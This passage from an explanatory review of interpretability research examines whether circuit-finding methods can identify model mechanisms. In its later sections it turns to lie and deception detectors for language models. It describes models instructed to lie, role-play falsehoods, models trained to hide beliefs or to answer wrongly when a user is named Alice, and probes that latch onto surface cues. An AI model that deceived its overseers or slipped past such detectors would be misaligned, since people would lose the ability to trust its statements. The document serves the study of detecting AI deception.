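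Comparisons within a single study also suggest that how well a question is specified matters more than the model's size. In the same 70-billion-parameter model, Prakash and colleagues could identify the contents of a lookback when their hypothesis predicted a distinctive answer, but not when several possibilities predicted the same one. Wu and Barez found a similar contrast in GPT-2 Small, using a standard task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. A circuit with 1,000 connections based on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits of the same size for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average, probably because averaging over many examples removes noise.

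Researchers know the correct answer to every addition problem, but they still disagree about how Llama and GPT-J find it. The heuristics and the Clock both give the right sum, and nobody has yet found an intervention that would clearly lead to different answers under the two explanations. The question was easier to settle for the stories because the tag for a drink and the word itself led to different answers after a swap.

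This pattern comes from only seven studies, and the researchers chose tasks that suited their methods. Nobody has varied model size and task specification independently. The models studied are well behind the most capable models of late 2026. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow. That could happen even if size itself is no obstacle to understanding, because more capable models can do more tasks for which nobody can write a causal graph.

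Researchers have already trained masks inside much larger models and found variables that pass demanding tests, which is encouraging for circuit probing. But those tests relied on knowing what the model should output after a swap. On an opaque task, researchers wouldn't know this, so they would need another way to tell a real circuit from a convenient set of neurons.

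## Does a large model have one circuit for each task?

A large model may not have exactly one circuit for each task, though researchers often write about "the" circuit as if it did. If it did, two competent searches would find roughly the same units, and removing those units would impair performance on the task and little else. Circuit probing makes a similar assumption on a smaller scale, because it looks for a single set of neurons in a block that computes a variable on every example in a dataset. The assumption fails if a model computes the same thing in two places, if its neurons serve many purposes, or if many different sets of units would pass the same tests. Researchers have studied these problems with methods other than circuit probing, so the consequences for circuit probing are inferences.

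### Spare copies and self-repair

Suppose a model is again continuing the opening "the keys to the cabinet", and two attention blocks, A and B, each add 1 along a direction in the residual stream that represents "plural subject". A later MLP block favours "are" if the total along that direction is at least 1, and "is" otherwise.

| Blocks left on | Total | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | are |
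| A only | 1 | are |
| B only | 1 | are |
| Neither | 0 | is |

If two blocks, A and B, can each produce a behaviour alone, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who ablates one block at a time will conclude that neither matters. Circuit probing also ablates one block at a time, so it would find a circuit in each block that passes the decoding test but fails the ablation test. Lepori and colleagues suggested this kind of redundancy to explain why they found no clear agreement circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

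A search for the smallest set of units that preserves the behaviour will keep one block and discard the other, because either is enough. A small change in the data could reverse the choice.

The compute needed to test combinations of blocks grows quickly as the combinations get larger. A model with 80 layers has 160 blocks, which make 12,720 pairs and about 670,000 triples. Removing every candidate circuit at once takes much less compute, but it shows only whether the circuits matter together.

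*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of redundancy in Llama-2 7B. While the model reasoned step by step, several parallel pathways wrote the same answer to the residual stream. Each drew on a different part of the text, such as the question or the model's own reasoning.

A spare copy may also do very little until the main copy stops working. Researchers found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when the main heads are removed. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023. Suppose one head contributes 3 to the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", and a backup head contributes 0.5. If the backup's contribution rises to 2.5 when the main head is removed, the difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, a drop of only 1, although the main head was contributing 3. A small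 drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a unit is unimportant.

### More features than neurons

Even if a model computes a variable in only one place, the neurons there may also be used in other computations. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a plural subject, that the network represents as a direction in its activations.

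Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share them if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A later block can read a feature by measuring how far the activation points in that feature's direction. When only B is present, the reading for B is 1 and the readings for A and C are −½ instead of 0. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, especially if a later nonlinear step discards negative readings. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold many more directions than dimensions, with almost all of them nearly perpendicular to one another.

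A researcher can remove A by switching off the first neuron, but this also damages B and C. With B present, the reading for B falls to ¾ and the reading for C moves to −¾. Switching off the second neuron leaves A intact but makes B and C identical. No choice of neurons removes A alone, because the features are directions that run across both neurons. Circuit probing can only keep or remove whole neurons, so it would have the same difficulty with any variable that a model stores this way.

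### Many explanations of a tiny network

Redundancy and superposition would be less of a problem if the standard tests always identified the right explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using networks small enough to search completely. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

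A network can compute XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either case. Both methods give the same answers but use different intermediate variables.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label the neurons with logical steps that fitted the neurons' activations.

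They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables when they swapped in values from other inputs. They found 159 assignments of variables to neurons with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. This result is harder to dismiss than the count of 85 circuits, which may exaggerate the problem because some circuits could differ only by a harmless extra connection. Swaps gave the most convincing evidence that the one-layer arithmetic models subtracted squares, but here they supported two incompatible algorithms in one network.

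The number of possible answers probably explains some of this contrast, since a wrong hypothesis is much more likely to pass by luck when there are two than when there are 113.

Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, which may also reduce the number, but nobody knows whether that offsets the effect of its size.

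Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks are very different from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also found it in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that works, even if others work too. Having several working explanations is a bigger problem for circuit probing, because its purpose is to establish which variable a model computes and where.

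### Consistent or specific, but not both

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model with billions of parameters, but researchers can check whether a task's circuit stays much the same across examples (consistency) and whether it is particular to that task (specificity). In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with two to four billion parameters.

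The models were tested on six tasks. Four were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, working out which of two people receives something, and finding an object's colour in a passage. The other two were answering easy and hard science questions from ARC, a collection of exam questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani estimated how strongly every unit influenced the right answer. They multiplied the change in the unit's activation between the original prompt and an altered one by a gradient, a measure of how sensitive the answer was to that unit. The top 10% of units formed the example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contained every unit that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Their measure of consistency, reuse, is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

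$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure specificity, they removed each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac15\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

For example, suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, while removing another task's circuit lowers it by 59 points on average. The gap is only 1 point, so the "addition circuit" is hardly specific to addition.

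Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with two ways of computing the gradient, EAP-IG and RelP. They also compared circuits of whole components with circuits of individual MLP neurons.

| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
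| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but barely specific, and the neuron circuits were the reverse. Setting the removed units to their average activation instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

Component circuits are not specific to their tasks because they overlap so much. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Addition's circuit was more specific. When Li and Subramani removed only the components it did not share with another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

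The neurons reused across examples matter, even though they are only a small part of what the model uses on any one example. Each example's circuit contained at least 23,000 neurons, of which roughly 900 to 1,400 belonged to the task's circuit. Removing this shared set reduced the models' accuracy by about half, on average, beyond the loss from removing a random set. For the task about who receives something, however, removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy.

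Li and Subramani tested whether superposition was the whole explanation by using circuits made of features instead of neurons. If so, these circuits might be both consistent and specific. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Gemma-2-2B, the only model they ran this test on, the feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

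The choice of scoring method also affected the circuit, more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of units they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. At the component level, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

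Li and Subramani consider the objection that shared circuits aren't necessarily a failure, because models may learn general-purpose operations, such as finding a piece of information earlier in the prompt, and use them in many tasks. The overlap would then be a real fact about the model, and the shared parts would be worth studying in their own right. The arithmetic results of de Varda and colleagues fit this view, since models did better on sums in words when they used the same units as for sums in digits. But some components may be shared only because every task needs them, just as every task needs a working embedding of the input. A high overlap doesn't show which explanation is correct.

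These results apply to circuit probing only by inference. Circuit probing learns one mask for a whole dataset rather than a circuit for each example, so reuse has no direct equivalent. It also selects neurons by how well they group the examples, not by their effect on the answer. The low reuse of neurons could still be a problem, because if different examples rely on largely different neurons, a single mask must either leave most of them out or combine neurons that the model doesn't use together. The specificity results are more encouraging, because circuit probing also works with neurons. However, Li and Subramani tested only tasks with short answers, on models much smaller than today's leading ones.

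### Twelve neurons that carry no content

A group of neurons can strongly affect a task without carrying the information researchers attribute to it. In a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 specific neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigated how much such a demonstration proves, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models.

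In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons for their effect on the answer and set them to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the right city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions.

Yavuz found no evidence that these neurons carried anything specific to the question, although by the usual standards they look like a circuit for recalling capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with their values from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were almost constant, with a median size of 2.53 and a typical difference of only 0.12 from their average over other questions. The model evidently depended on this steady signal.

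Lepori and colleagues relied on the same kind of comparison with random neurons in GPT-2. Circuit probing's decoding test offers some protection here, because a circuit with a constant output could not distinguish singular subjects from plural ones. However, a circuit could contain some neurons that carry grammatical number and others that supply a steady signal, and the ablation would remove both. Setting the neurons to their average activation would be a better test, since it would remove the information about number but keep the steady signal.

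### Different neurons, same answer

Yavuz's other experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had on the simpler question about the main character. The model then began its answer with the name from the first step for 9 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Doing the same to random neurons never changed an answer.

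Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Far fewer than 12 neurons were usually enough to make the model prefer the intermediate name. On the question about *The Lion King*, the smallest effective subset had 4, 8 or 7 neurons, depending on the model. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the effect on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

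These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects mostly added up. Suppose the model prefers "Scar" by 1.5 logits and each of six neurons can move it towards "Simba" by 1. Any two of them will then change the answer, so the six can form three separate pairs that each work, even if all six contribute to one computation. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model's initial preference was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and describes the comparison as exploratory.

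The neurons' effect carried over to rephrasings of their own question but was much weaker on other questions. But replacing their activations with those from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was simple disruption.

This small, single-author study used at most 11 two-step questions per model, tested only models with fewer than two billion parameters, and compared each chosen group with just one random group. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the logits and didn't check what text the model would produce. The warning about random controls is still persuasive, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a group can pass them without carrying the expected content.

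### When different circuits do the same thing

Many circuits that pass the same tests might describe many mechanisms or just one. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with a simple copying task. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. It should produce the target word next. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare.

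They built separate circuits for four ranges of word frequency, and for a mixture of the four, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their search starts with all the connections between components and deletes a connection if replacing the value it carries with the value from an altered prompt barely changes the output. They ran each search three times, with newly sampled words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

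Circuits for the same frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits for different ranges, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. This at first suggested that the circuits were specialised, but searches within the same range gave inconsistent results. In the largest model, two such searches found circuits with an overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for different ranges.

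Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether these differences affected what the circuits did. Within a frequency range, a circuit from one search did as well on another search's examples as on its own, to within about 2%. They also added the connections found only in one range's circuit to the connections common to all the circuits. This improved accuracy on other ranges by 81 to 97% as much as on that range. Connections specialised for one range should have helped that range much more than the others.

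In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits therefore seem to be different samples from one redundant mechanism, as we would expect from the example with blocks A and B, where a search can keep either copy.

A negative result like this could mean the tests are too weak to detect a real difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure but worked across frequency ranges.

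These results soften Méloux and colleagues' conclusion but don't contradict it. The tests on the tiny XOR network could not distinguish between different algorithms, whereas the circuits in the Pythia models used different connections to do what appears to be the same job. The results also make the small overlap between the two circuits for grammatical number in GPT-2 Small harder to interpret, because repeated searches for a single computation can find circuits that differ almost as much as those found under different conditions.

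### The prompts help decide the circuit

Changing the structure of prompts, unlike changing word frequency, might change what a model has to do. A dataset could then contain examples that the model handles in different ways. To create such a dataset, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first combined addition problems with prompts that list which object is in which box and leave the model to name the object in one of them. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for a single circuit containing 5% of the model's connections.

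| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a negative score means it is worse than having no circuit. The addition circuit and the box circuit each fail on the other's task, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. The circuit from the mixed prompts does well on both. Of its connections, 28% also appear in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. It is therefore mostly two circuits joined together, which can't be seen from its high scores.

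The same thing could happen by accident within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or kind of words, and found a circuit for each variant. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

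Most of these pairs (101 of 136) come from the boxes task. When only one circuit in a pair works on the other variant, the evidence is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. The 7 pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task.

Rai and colleagues' results also agree with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues on similar tasks. One of their four tasks was to continue a repeated sequence, and all nine of its pairs worked in both directions. Copying may have a single mechanism, whereas looking up the contents of a box has several.

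As a remedy, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples before looking for circuits. They clustered the examples by which connections mattered for each one, without using task or variant labels. The clusters correctly separated the different tasks, as well as the two variants in all 7 pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other variant. For the remaining pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method reveals only the clearest differences.

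Circuit probing could merge mechanisms in a similar way. If a model used different procedures to find the subject in "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys that the man lost", a mask trained on both could keep neurons for both procedures and still group the examples well. Lepori and colleagues ran a useful check on this. They found that removing their GPT-2 Small circuits also impaired performance on openings with two distractors, which they had not used in the search.

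### Another way to divide a model

Heads and neurons are convenient units because programmers defined them, but a model need not organise its computations along those lines. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose learning the units from the model's weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

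$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to how much of its input lies along the direction $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount along the direction $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle handle superposition. In the example with three features and two neurons, each feature could have its own piece, and the three pieces would write along $A$, $B$ and $C$. Removing the piece for $A$ would leave $B$ and $C$ unchanged, which is impossible when removing $A$ by removing neurons.

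The same matrix can be the sum of many different sets of pieces, so the method needs a way to choose among them. Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to have four properties:

- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing the others, in any combination, doesn't change the output on that input.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

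The third property is the most demanding. Many searches test a circuit only by removing everything outside it at once. Here, the training process searches for the combination of full or partial removals that does the most damage. This makes it harder for a set of pieces to pass just because two errors cancel out.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the pieces were easy to interpret and that those in attention layers typically spanned several heads. If so, a search that can only keep or remove whole heads would divide some computations in the wrong places. They also used what they learned to hand-edit the part of the model that predicts emotions.

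A search like circuit probing could in principle learn a mask over these pieces instead of over neurons. That would address the problem of shared neurons, but the decomposition would first have to work on much larger models. Masking pieces also might not resolve redundancy. In the example with blocks A and B, the model needs only one of the two copies, so a decomposition could satisfy all four properties with either copy marked as necessary.

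## What if nobody knows the variable's true value?

Circuit probing requires a label for every training input. Labeling a noun as singular or plural is easy, but nobody can tell from the text whether a model believes its own answer or intends to mislead someone. Researchers care about these cases because a reliable lie detector would help them check whether a model is safe.

### Falsehoods, lies and deception

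Suppose a model says that the Earth is flat. Researchers know the statement is false, but it is a lie only if the model also believes it is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses this definition of lying. Deception also requires intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) counts a falsehood as strategic deception only if the model is trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

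They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The owner ends up with a false belief, but the dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. It would help to know whether the dog keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a fair idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. A chatbot also does little except talk, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believed.

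Asking the model what it believes isn't enough, since a model that lied once may lie again. Any method that did establish the model's belief would itself be a kind of lie detector. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can already detect, as Cooney and colleagues point out.

### How a cue can pass for the variable

In that case, researchers use substitute labels, such as whether they told the model to lie. But a probe may learn some cue that usually accompanies the label. Suppose half the examples have the label "lie", and a surface cue agrees with the label 95% of the time. A probe that reads only the cue will score 95%, even on new examples from the same source. On data where the cue and the label are independent, its accuracy falls to chance, 50%. If the cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the probe scores 10%. A score far below chance is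 therefore a sign that the probe has learned the wrong thing rather than nothing.

Control tasks with random labels wouldn't catch this, because the probe hasn't memorised anything and the cue is in the activations. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* warned of the problem in 2024, noting that researchers had trained early truth probes on one or a few datasets and tested them on similar ones.

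A substitute label can even favour the wrong probe. Suppose the label records whether researchers told the model to lie. They do so in half the prompts, and the model lies in 90% of those and none of the others. A perfect lie detector would disagree with the label whenever the model disobeyed, so it would score 95%. A probe that detected only the instruction would score 100%.

### Instructed lies

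Something like this seems to have happened in Kumar's (2026) *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Kumar asked Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters 1,000 factual questions, once telling them to be honest and once telling them to answer falsely. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the right answer anyway. If so, a perfect detector of false answers would agree with only about 80 to 86% of the labels, but Kumar's probes agreed with 98%.

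The probes also did about equally well whether or not the model had lied. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 when the answer was false and 0.998 when it was correct. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. Kumar notes that the probes could be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but they could equally be detecting the instruction.

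The best-known result comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), which trained a probe on true statements that followed either an honest or a dishonest instruction. According to Cooney and colleagues, the paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on only 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the alarm threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the paper described using an average for each response. Correcting this reduced the detection rate on role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%, which is still far better than chance in a setting that differs from the training data.

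### Role-play

Role-play makes it easier to get a model to say false things, but an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying. Smith and colleagues looked at a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before giving the false assurance. A benchmark would label the answer dishonest, but the model seems to have treated the prompt as a creative writing exercise.

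A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its false answer was sincere, and the label "lie" is wrong.

Probes trained on such data can flag text that has the style of deception but isn't deceptive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on harmless text, including sarcasm, games of "wrong answers only", and requests to translate or recite someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive.

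von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran the most informative comparison. They asked three models factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept 8,916 responses. They avoided the question of what the character believes by counting a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

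In this dataset, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the same character prompt. In a separate test, they asked simple questions that came with a formatting rule, such as "What is 7 + 6?" with the answer required in square brackets. They compared a right answer that broke the rule, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". The table shows AUROC for separating true answers from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

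| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Right answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
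| The same, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes all did well when the prompts differed, but two of them fell below chance when the prompts were the same. All five fell below chance on the formatting test. This suggests that they had partly learned to recognise whether an answer follows instructions, which honest answers usually do in ordinary use.

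### Models trained to hide something

Another approach is to train a model to have a secret and then ask about it. For example, a model might learn to treat every user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The researcher then knows what the model was supposed to learn, but not whether it learned a belief or just a habit of giving certain answers. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, and a probe trained on its answers might learn to detect the name.

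Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available models of this kind and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only examples in which that reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief influenced other tasks; for instance, the model that took the user to be a woman used feminine word forms when it translated her sentences into French. The models with a hidden belief about the user's gender made the intended assumption in 60% of new cases for one Qwen version and 78% for the other.

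The detectors did much worse on these models than on lies told under instruction. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, and chance is 0.5. It fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", and from 0.85 to 0.50 for a detector based on the model's answers to unrelated questions.

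The Goldowsky-Dill probe failed partly because its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. It still usually ranked lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. The probe also failed when the researchers instructed a Qwen model to keep the gender secret without training it to, so training can't be the whole explanation. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that case, which suggests that training the secret into the model weakened this probe.

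A second language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. But it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. This is an example of the circularity problem, since the method used to verify the labels favours detectors that work the same way.

In some datasets, the labels may be wrong. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers both instructed and trained lies, and Cooney and colleagues report that two families of detectors scored near chance in many of its settings. One part of it puts a model under pressure not to help with a dangerous request and labels its wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as lies. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the labels for Llama 3.3 70B, its labels differed for 34% of the answers marked "lie" and 13% of those marked "honest". The checker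 makes mistakes too, but the answer key seems to contain many errors, which can cause a truthful answer to be labeled a lie. The low scores on this part may reflect bad labels as well as bad detectors.

### Probes that work in new settings

Despite these failures, models may still have usable information about truth. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters on instructed lies with a wide range of motives, and detection tended to be better in more capable models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain statements also separated true from false in a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. The paper warns that these probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes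 it.

More varied training data can help a lot. Changes in writing style, such as pirate talk, reduced Kumar's ordinary probes to chance in the largest model. Probes trained on four styles had an average AUROC of about 0.98 on four styles they had not seen. These probes don't depend on one writing style, but they may still be detecting instructions rather than deception, because the honest and deceptive answers followed different instructions. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) explores another remedy, training probes on only some of the activations' principal directions so that they can't use misleading ones.

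The last row of the table shows the most encouraging result. von Klinski and colleagues trained that probe partly on questions where the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer. On those questions, the wrong answer both followed the instruction and was far more likely, so the probe could not use either cue as a substitute for truth. Its perfect scores on tests built around those cues are not very surprising, but it also worked on the characters, which it had not seen in training, with an AUROC of at least 0.900 in all three models.

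It succeeds, though, on an easier problem. Von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their data has no cases where "what the model believes" and "what is true" have different labels. They also think that unknown cues remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for specific cues almost perfectly, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

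### Would finding a circuit help?

No published work appears to have used circuit probing to look for belief or deception. A likely weakness is that the neurons it finds could carry an instruction to lie rather than an intention to deceive. Suppose a researcher labels examples by whether the prompt includes an instruction to lie, and the search finds neurons whose output separates the two groups. Removing them makes the model tell the truth, while removing random neurons changes nothing. Neurons that carry only the instruction would produce the same result, because a model that loses the instruction to lie will answer normally. The ablation therefore shows that the neurons affect the answer, but not that they carry an intention to deceive.

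Ablation helps rule out information that the model doesn't use, but models use most of the cues that mislead deception probes. A model can't follow an instruction or play a character without some representation of it, so circuits for these cues could easily pass an ablation test.

A failed ablation would also be hard to interpret. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it, so a circuit could help detect deception even if removing it had little effect.

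Gupta and colleagues point to work on refusal as a better example of causal evidence. Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from each of several models, which then stopped refusing harmful requests while their general abilities barely changed. Refusal is a much easier target than deception because anyone can see whether a model has refused, so the label isn't in doubt.

There may also be no single circuit for deception. Smith and colleagues compare a model that lies to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any part that represents "discovered attack". A model's lies could likewise follow a pattern that humans recognise without sharing a mechanism. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate detectors for different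 kinds of deception. Kumar's results also support this, since a probe trained on instructed lies in the largest model had an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset where the model contradicted its own apparent beliefs.

Researchers could test a circuit, like a probe, on data that separates a cue from the label. If a set of neurons represents truth, its output should still distinguish "(13)" from "[11]" when only the wrong answer obeys the formatting rule. Researchers can build that test because they know that 7 + 6 is 13. To test a circuit for intent, they would need examples in which the model meant to deceive without any of the usual cues, and an independent way of knowing that it meant to.

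## Can the usual scores tell a right circuit from a wrong one?

Researchers can test a circuit without knowing any variable's true value. They replace everything outside the circuit and check whether it still gives the same answers as the full model. They can do this on any task, and most circuit studies report a score of this kind, but a good score doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is right. To find out how often it does, researchers have used small models whose circuits they built themselves.

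### Faithful, sufficient, necessary, minimal

Let $m$ measure a behaviour, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

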